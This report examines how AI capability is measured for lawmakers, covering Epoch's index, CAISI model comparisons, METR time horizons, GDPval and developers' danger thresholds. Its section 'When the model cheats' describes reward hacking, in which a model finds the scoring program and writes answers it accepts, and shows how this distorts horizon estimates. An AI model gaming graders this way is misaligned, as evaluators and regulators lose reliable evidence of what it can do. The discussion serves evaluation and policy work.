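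Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI instead fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 has no meaning by itself, but differences between scores are comparable, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

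The paper's figures give a rough idea of how a lead in the index translates into test scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart in the index, so a lead of 10 points is about 0.42 units. If one model scores 50% on a test with the same slope as WinoGrande, a model 10 points ahead would score about 60%, and more on a steeper test.

Epoch AI fixes two models as reference points but estimates all the scores together, so a new model or a new set of results can shift the score of a model whose own results haven't changed. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch gave GPT-4 a score of 125.8. Globaia, an outside dashboard that uses Epoch's data, shows 122 for the same model. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, hasn't changed, so if Globaia copied the number correctly, the difference comes from the estimation. Epoch says it may also revisit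 the two reference points. A model near a legal threshold could therefore cross it without anyone retraining or retesting it.

### Recent values and rate of growth

The index has risen steadily since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, a score of 142.7 and o3, from April 2025, 147.1. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 by definition. In June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put that model at 167 in September. Globaia's undated dashboard shows 174 for the best model, but it may use a later estimate on a slightly stretched scale, so the seven-point difference can't be taken as progress.

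Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At 14 points a year, Claude Fable 5's one-point lead was equal to less than a month of progress. The lead was also smaller than the usual uncertainty in a score. For example, Epoch's 90% interval for o1 is 140.9 to 143.7.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. However, it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration, so they recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate, not as proof. In the real data, they found that the pace had nearly doubled around April 2024.

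The same scores can be used to estimate how quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated. Ho and colleagues looked at families of Llama models. Meta had trained the models in each family with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Within a family, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of capability. The best models improved by about 0.3 units a year more than their additional compute could explain. Getting that extra 0.3 units from compute alone would have taken about six times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mainly because one of the three families' results was very different from the others. It is still some evidence that the older estimate of 2.5 times a year may be too low.

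### How NIST's centre compares Chinese and US models

NIST's testing unit, CAISI, has used item response theory to compare Chinese models with American ones. These Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, so CAISI can run them on its own servers.

CAISI did not always combine the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In December, CAISI (2025) published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as a table of eight benchmarks in four domains. The model scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5, but only 40% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI concluded that it was the best Chinese model so far but still behind the leading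 American ones. The table couldn't show how far behind it was overall.

The spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro did answer that question. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were tests that developers were unlikely to have trained on: the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. CAISI wrote PortBench and hasn't published it.

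| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
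| Mathematics | Three competitions | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI's method works with individual tasks, whereas Epoch's works with whole benchmarks. It also leaves out Epoch's slope, so the chance of success depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. It gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain.

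The combined scores are scaled like chess ratings, so a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, which makes its odds about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI also expressed the gap in months. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so CAISI put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the frontier. Months are easier for a legislator to understand than points, but the size of the lag also depends on how fast American models improve. If they improved more slowly, the same difference in ability would equal more months.

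By July, CAISI was fitting a separate scale for cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

The drop in the estimated lag from eight months to six doesn't show that China is catching up overall, because the two estimates used different benchmarks. The 15 benchmarks behind the July score included no test of abstract reasoning, which was one of the five equally weighted domains in the DeepSeek evaluation and one where DeepSeek V4 did badly. CAISI also added ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks. The GLM-5.2 report doesn't say how much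 these changes affected the estimated lag.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, and only on cyber skills. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models, but doesn't estimate its lag in months. Kimi K3's combined cyber score comes from the 41 tasks of a single benchmark, ExploitBench, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. Item response theory can produce a score from very little data, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether it is based on one test or a dozen.

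### One number and uneven abilities

Using a single scale means assuming that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything, which Ho and colleagues say is false. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests programming, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A model that is excellent at programming and weak at images gets an overall score somewhere in the middle, which doesn't describe either ability.

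They defend the single number because it predicts results fairly well, and most models that are good at one kind of test are also good at the others. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. It also predicts time horizon well, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The combined score explained 85% of the variation in time horizons, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

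Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data and found that two numbers per model explain most of the differences in scores. One is roughly the general ability that the index measures. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because models with a lot of it are strong at programming and weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are.

A multi-dimensional scale uses several such numbers. Instead of one capability C, each model has, for example, a programming ability P and a mathematics ability M, and each benchmark has a weight for both. The formula becomes:

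score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(pP + mM − D)))

Suppose one model has P = 2 and M = 0, and a second has P = 0 and M = 2. They might get the same score on a single scale. But on a pure programming test with p = 1, m = 0 and D = 1, the formula predicts 73% for the first model, which is better at programming, and 27% for the second.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, rebuilds Epoch's index with four dimensions and adds results from people. It calls putting humans and AI on a single axis "arguably quite objectionable" because their strengths are so different. More dimensions describe a model better but require more data. With four abilities per model, there are four times as many capabilities to estimate from the same scores, and Epoch's table of scores is already mostly empty. The dimensions also come without labels, so someone has to look at which tests go together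 and decide what ability they share.

Epoch AI takes a simpler approach and publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. If a model has a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155, it does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160, but worse than that model on other tests. Each separate score can be based on as few as two benchmarks in its domain, so it can be noisy. A few scores like these are probably more useful to a regulator than abstract dimensions, because it is clear from the start which tests each score uses.

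### The choice of tests

A combined score depends on which benchmarks it includes. For example, on the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, DeepSeek V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, so it was about two months behind. On CAISI's tests, it was eight months behind, though both sides may have measured correctly.

CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it couldn't pick those that made the Chinese model look bad, but the set could still be unbalanced. DeepSeek V4 was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in the three mathematics competitions and far behind on ARC-AGI-2. The competitions shared the weight of one domain, while ARC-AGI-2 was the only test in its domain. A different and equally defensible weighting would have given a different lag.

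Epoch's index has a similar problem. Because it uses whole benchmarks, splitting one into two halves nearly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same. Ho and colleagues point this out, and they think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. To see how much the choice of benchmarks mattered, they repeated the calculation 100 times with a random part of the collection removed. The best models usually improved by between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the main estimate of 0.55, so the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. However, removing benchmarks at random can't reveal a bias that most of them share, because most of the remaining benchmarks would still have it.

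Developers may also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared scores on the benchmarks that leading developers report with scores on those they don't. Averaged over all developers, models did better on the reported ones by 0.12 units, about two or three months of progress, but chance could explain a difference of that size. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively than others. If so, its index understates how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. CAISI's results also suggest this. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the unpublished PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

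Other organisations combine tests in their own ways. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, but dropped to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* uses a narrower index for mathematics, built from results on individual questions. Anthropic used its own version of Epoch's index to assess Claude Mythos Preview, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. That version includes internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't reproduce the score.

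Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* raises the more basic objection that an average score gives little information about why a model succeeds or whether its ability carries over to anything outside the test. Item response theory, unlike an average, separates a model's ability from the difficulty of the tests, but it provides no information about anything the tests leave out. Better statistics also can't fix faulty questions or scores inflated by contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

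### Narrow models that are dangerous

A specialised model may be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general tests, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores on its index, so a law that relied on the index could miss a small model trained only to exploit software flaws.

The general index provides little evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Of the 38 benchmarks in the paper by Ho and colleagues, only Cybench is specifically about cyberattacks, and none tests whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A high score may still be a warning sign, because a model that is good at most tasks is likely to be good at dangerous ones too, but a low score is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

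Separate scales solve part of this problem. Epoch AI's cyber score includes tests that its general index doesn't use, and it can cover models that have no general score. CAISI's cyber scale put GLM-5.2 about two months closer to the American frontier than its overall scale did. But someone first has to write suitable tests for each danger and run them on enough models. Epoch's separate scores cover mathematics, software and cyber, but not biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

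## Measuring by the human work a model can do

A combined benchmark score can rank models, but its points mean little to a legislator. Human working time is easier to understand. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, proposed this unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. In 2023, GPT-4 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person four minutes, and by early 2026 the best model could complete about half of those that take 12 hours.

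A model's time horizon does not measure how long it can work without supervision, though people often read it that way. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that when a model succeeds at a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

### How METR computes it

In the first half of 2026, METR's test set had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to projects that take more than a day of work. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

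METR first pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience, on average, to do the tasks, and times them. They mostly get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three people succeed in two, four and eight hours, the task counts as a four-hour task, because the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8 is 4. When too few people succeed, an expert estimates the time instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this happened for 29% of the tasks.

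The people who do the tasks have never seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Next, METR gives the model the same tasks. Its staff use a small practice set to choose and adjust the harness, then launch six runs of every task in the main set. Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model can produce. The staff also look for runs in which the model cheated. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

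The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log2(h / t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and p is the model's chance of success. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. The 50% horizon h and the slope β are the values that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Every doubling of t lowers the log-odds by β. This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI's index uses, but with human working time in place of a difficulty estimated from the scores.

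Claude Opus 4.5's results illustrate how to read the curve. On METR's original set of 170 tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 289 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, a difference of about 3.4 doublings. Over that range, the log-odds of success fall from 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4-to-1 odds, or 80%) to 0 (even odds, or 50%), which is about 0.4 per doubling. On a task twice as long as the 50% horizon, the log-odds are therefore about −0.4, which is a 40% chance of success.

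| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the horizon depends heavily on the reliability chosen. A law that covered models with a horizon of at least four hours would cover Opus 4.5 at 50% reliability, but at 80% the model would be far below that threshold. At 99%, the curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

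*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also remarks on the gap between the 50% and 80% figures. If a model had the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success rate would fall exponentially with task length, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would be 93 minutes instead of 27. Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. Models fail at some spatial reasoning problems that people solve in seconds, but can quickly do other work that would take a person extremely long.

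A model with a 50% success rate can still get consistent results on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An employer or attacker who knows which tasks a model can do may therefore find it much more reliable than its horizon suggests.

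### The series and its doubling time

In January 2026, METR replaced its original tasks with the current 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The first five rows below come from those estimates. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
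|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

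METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so its later figures for the first five models differ somewhat from these. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Nobody doubts that the horizon has grown exponentially, but estimates of the rate depend on the starting date and on the tasks.

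| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. If a model has a horizon of 12 hours, its successor a year later would have a horizon of 44 hours on the slow estimate and about 200 hours on the fast one. A regulator who wants to know when models will pass some threshold therefore gets very different answers from the same organisation's data.

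The faster rates are also based on fewer models and a shorter period. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that time horizons are growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers have been rapidly increasing the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep doing so once that share is large.

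Part of the difference in the table comes from the change of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new set, and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of these models had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had no strict rule for choosing them, and it concluded that it needs to define more carefully what its tasks are supposed to represent.

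Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential trend but question what an increase in the horizon means. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount, whereas they estimate this relationship from the data. They find that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. They see no reason to expect a regular pattern for tasks longer than those METR has tried. A legal threshold at 100 hours could therefore be slightly harder for a model to reach than one at 50, or much harder.

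### Too few long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the task set has too few long tasks. The longest of its 228 tasks take people about 30 hours, and very few take 16 hours or more. If a model succeeds at nearly everything up to that length, it fails too rarely to show where its success rate falls to half. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated.

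The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that makes all the tasks look longer raises the horizons of old and new models alike. But the horizons themselves shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times are all wrong in the same direction by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, so a reported ten hours could be anything from about four to 23. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

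He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too. So the trend is better supported than any single horizon. That suits tracking progress, but a legal threshold depends on the single horizon.

New tasks would help, but they would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Two attempts at every task would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. METR typically uses about four attempts per task, which would double both figures. A government could afford this, and could reuse the human completion times for every later model. It would still have to pay to replace any tasks that leaked or became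 too easy for models.

### When the model cheats

A model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for example by finding the scoring program and writing an answer that the program will accept. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for such runs using keywords and other language models. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

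METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the model's cheating was scored. Counting cheated runs as failures lowers the horizon, counting them as successes raises it, and leaving them out means the estimate rests on fewer tasks. Near the top of the range, where there are few long tasks, changing a handful of results can move the estimate by days.

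None of these treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown whether it can do it. Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate of proven ability, which makes sense for someone deciding whether to use the model for work. It is a poor choice for a regulator who wants to know the most a model could do, because the model might be able to do the task once its developer trains the cheating away. Until then, a model that cheats often would get a lower score, and its developer might escape regulation. Any law based on time horizon would have to specify how to score these runs, and should probably require evaluators to report separately how often the model cheated.

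### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on public models' ability to speed up AI research and development. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR's update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on programming. When models had to design new tests for AI models, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments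 less well than people did.

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so models have improved most at that sort of work. METR's older tasks were all scored automatically and were therefore close to what developers train for. Epoch AI similarly noted that its own evidence of faster progress came mostly from programming and mathematics. METR's new tasks are more like real research, but people have to judge the answers, which costs more and leaves more room for disagreement.

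### Writing a time horizon into law

A statute could cover any model that completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a 40-hour week. A member of parliament could understand that threshold and argue about whether it should be a day or a month instead. However, the people timed on these tasks would have to work without AI, or the same task would appear to get shorter every year.

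The public may understand the unit and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share the chart for often implying that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and goals that no program can score. Models also did worse when METR's researchers judged the models' work as a whole than when a program checked it.

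The software horizon is a bad guide to other fields. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a simplified version of the method to other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. On video-understanding tasks, how long a task took humans was hardly related to whether models succeeded, so the horizon had little meaning.

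For a regulator, the measure is therefore most useful where the danger involves long chains of technical work on computers, and evaluators already compute separate horizons for cyberattacks. It would be a weak basis for a general definition of a powerful model, and it could not be used to judge how much a model helps with biological weapons. Measuring a horizon also requires a finished model and a week or two of testing. METR skips some important releases because it lacks the staff. For much of 2026, it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

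### Grading real paid work

A test can cover more of the economy by taking tasks from people's actual jobs and judging whether the model's work is good enough. OpenAI did this in GDPval, published in September 2025, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

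The model receives the request with any accompanying files and produces a finished document. Another professional from the same occupation then compares it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. The main result is the share of comparisons in which the model's work is judged better or equally good. If graders prefer the model's work in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer the human's in 45 and call 15 a tie, the model scores 55%, even though graders preferred the human's work more often.

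When OpenAI launched the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at just under 48%. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Both scores are for the company's own products on its own test, and the graders are not very consistent. In OpenAI's original study, two human experts agreed about 71% of the time.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI systems on 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Its creators bought the projects from people who had already completed them for pay. Together, the projects had cost more than $140,000 and taken over 6,000 hours. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at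 least equal to the freelancer's.

The best system at launch, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Because every project has a price, the index can also express the result in dollars. If those six had paid $200 each, Manus would have earned $1,200, less than 1% of the projects' total value. The launch result predates Claude Opus 4.5 and later models, so it is a poor guide to what models can do now.

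In autumn 2025, models came close to human experts on GDPval but failed nearly everything on the test of freelance projects. Although both tests use real work and human judges, GDPval's tasks are clearly stated and mostly call for a document, while a freelance project can require dozens of files in unusual formats that have to work together. An official who knew only one of the two results would have misjudged how much paid work AI could do.

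These tests can show a government worried about jobs which occupations models are starting to do work in. They focus much less on software than METR's tasks do. But human experts have to judge each new model's results, so the tests are even harder to run quickly. They are also of little use for measuring danger, because writing good nursing plans doesn't make a model a security risk, and the most harmful uses of AI aren't among the jobs that clients advertise on a freelance site.

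### Research that models do for their own developers

AI companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones. If models do most of this work, progress may speed up and people may find it harder to notice mistakes or sabotage. Some researchers therefore want to measure how much of the work models do, and a federal bill would have NIST track this.

Anthropic publishes such an index and reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic supplied the data, decided what counts as leading and used its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

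Even an honestly reported share is hard to interpret. Suppose an index counted 100 projects, of which people led 74 and a model led 26 small ones that nobody would have done before. The index would show 26%, but people would be leading as many projects as before. The share could also rise because researchers had learned to divide their work into pieces that a model can handle.

OpenAI publishes the success rates of its models on research tasks inside the company. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that AI systems finished 46% of tasks of that length without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The systems succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the programming for the software that serves models to users. The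 Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If each range of task lengths is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. METR's own estimate for the best public model in May was 16 hours or more. At 80% reliability, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, almost no growth, but a curve drawn through two points is unreliable that far from them.

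*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart, and the forecasts that extend it, greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam finds that at 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. He argues that real work is messier than tasks a machine can score.

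He is probably right about the direction of the gap, and METR gives similar reasons for caution. The size of the gap is less certain because METR and OpenAI measure hours differently. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI estimates how long the work would take a person, presumably one who knows the company's systems well. A job that takes such a person two hours might take a newcomer all day. OpenAI's figures also depend on what its researchers chose to delegate.

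METR has tried to measure directly how the use of AI affects AI progress. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published a report on 5 November 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain. People still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

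In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model gave a far higher average estimate, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, and even an accurate estimate wouldn't mean that the company was moving 12 times as fast. If a researcher used to spend half the week on work that now goes 12 times as fast and the other half waiting for experiments, the whole week's work gets done only about 1.8 times as fast.

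The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it was confidential and could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR is at least separate from the company it assessed, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether it can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on.

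A regulator could get early warning from these measures, since they cover models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. METR's study included several such models. But the measures describe a company's work and can't show which of its models is dangerous, so they are better suited to a reporting requirement than to a rule about which models to test. To rely on them, a regulator would need common definitions of a task and of human help, and its auditors would need a legal right to see the records that Anthropic withheld.

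## Testing for one dangerous ability

A government worried about cyberattacks or chemical weapons can test whether a model can carry out such an attack, or how much it would help someone make such a weapon, without measuring the model's general capability. Such a test can identify a small model trained only to exploit software flaws, which a general index may miss, and it doesn't flag a model for being excellent at harmless work. The regulator also has to name the risk it has in mind, as Hooker wanted. The drawback is that each danger needs its own test, so a danger nobody has thought of goes untested.

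### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The leading AI companies already work this way. In their safety frameworks, they promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain abilities, which they describe in words rather than scores. The table paraphrases some of the thresholds in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The companies revise these documents often.

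| Danger | Developer | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI ("High") | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI ("Critical") | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Anthropic | Significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain and use such weapons |
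| Cyberattacks | OpenAI ("High") | Remove what now limits the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| Cyberattacks | Google DeepMind | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic | Do all the work of a junior researcher who works remotely |

Only Google DeepMind's threshold contains a number, but it refers to the cost of a cyberattack, which nobody routinely measures. The other thresholds depend on words like "meaningful" and "significantly", which two honest evaluators could interpret differently.

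Most of these thresholds are about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. The result depends on which tools the people without the model can use. If they can use last year's models, each new model adds only a little, even though the total help available keeps growing. OpenAI avoids this by comparing with the tools that existed in 2021. A law based on uplift would need a fixed baseline too.

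To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI starts with quick automated tests. If the scores are high, it can move to slower work, such as consulting experts or commissioning laboratory studies, and an internal safety group weighs all the evidence. Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each threshold to give itself time to prepare. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks, but the company judged that the model had not reached the threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time required a full assessment after, among other things, a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the operation count adjusted for better methods. So even a company with complete access to its own models relied partly on a form of compute to decide when to assess them fully.

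Companies have also added safeguards before confirming that a model had a dangerous ability. In May 2025, Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, but it put the model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

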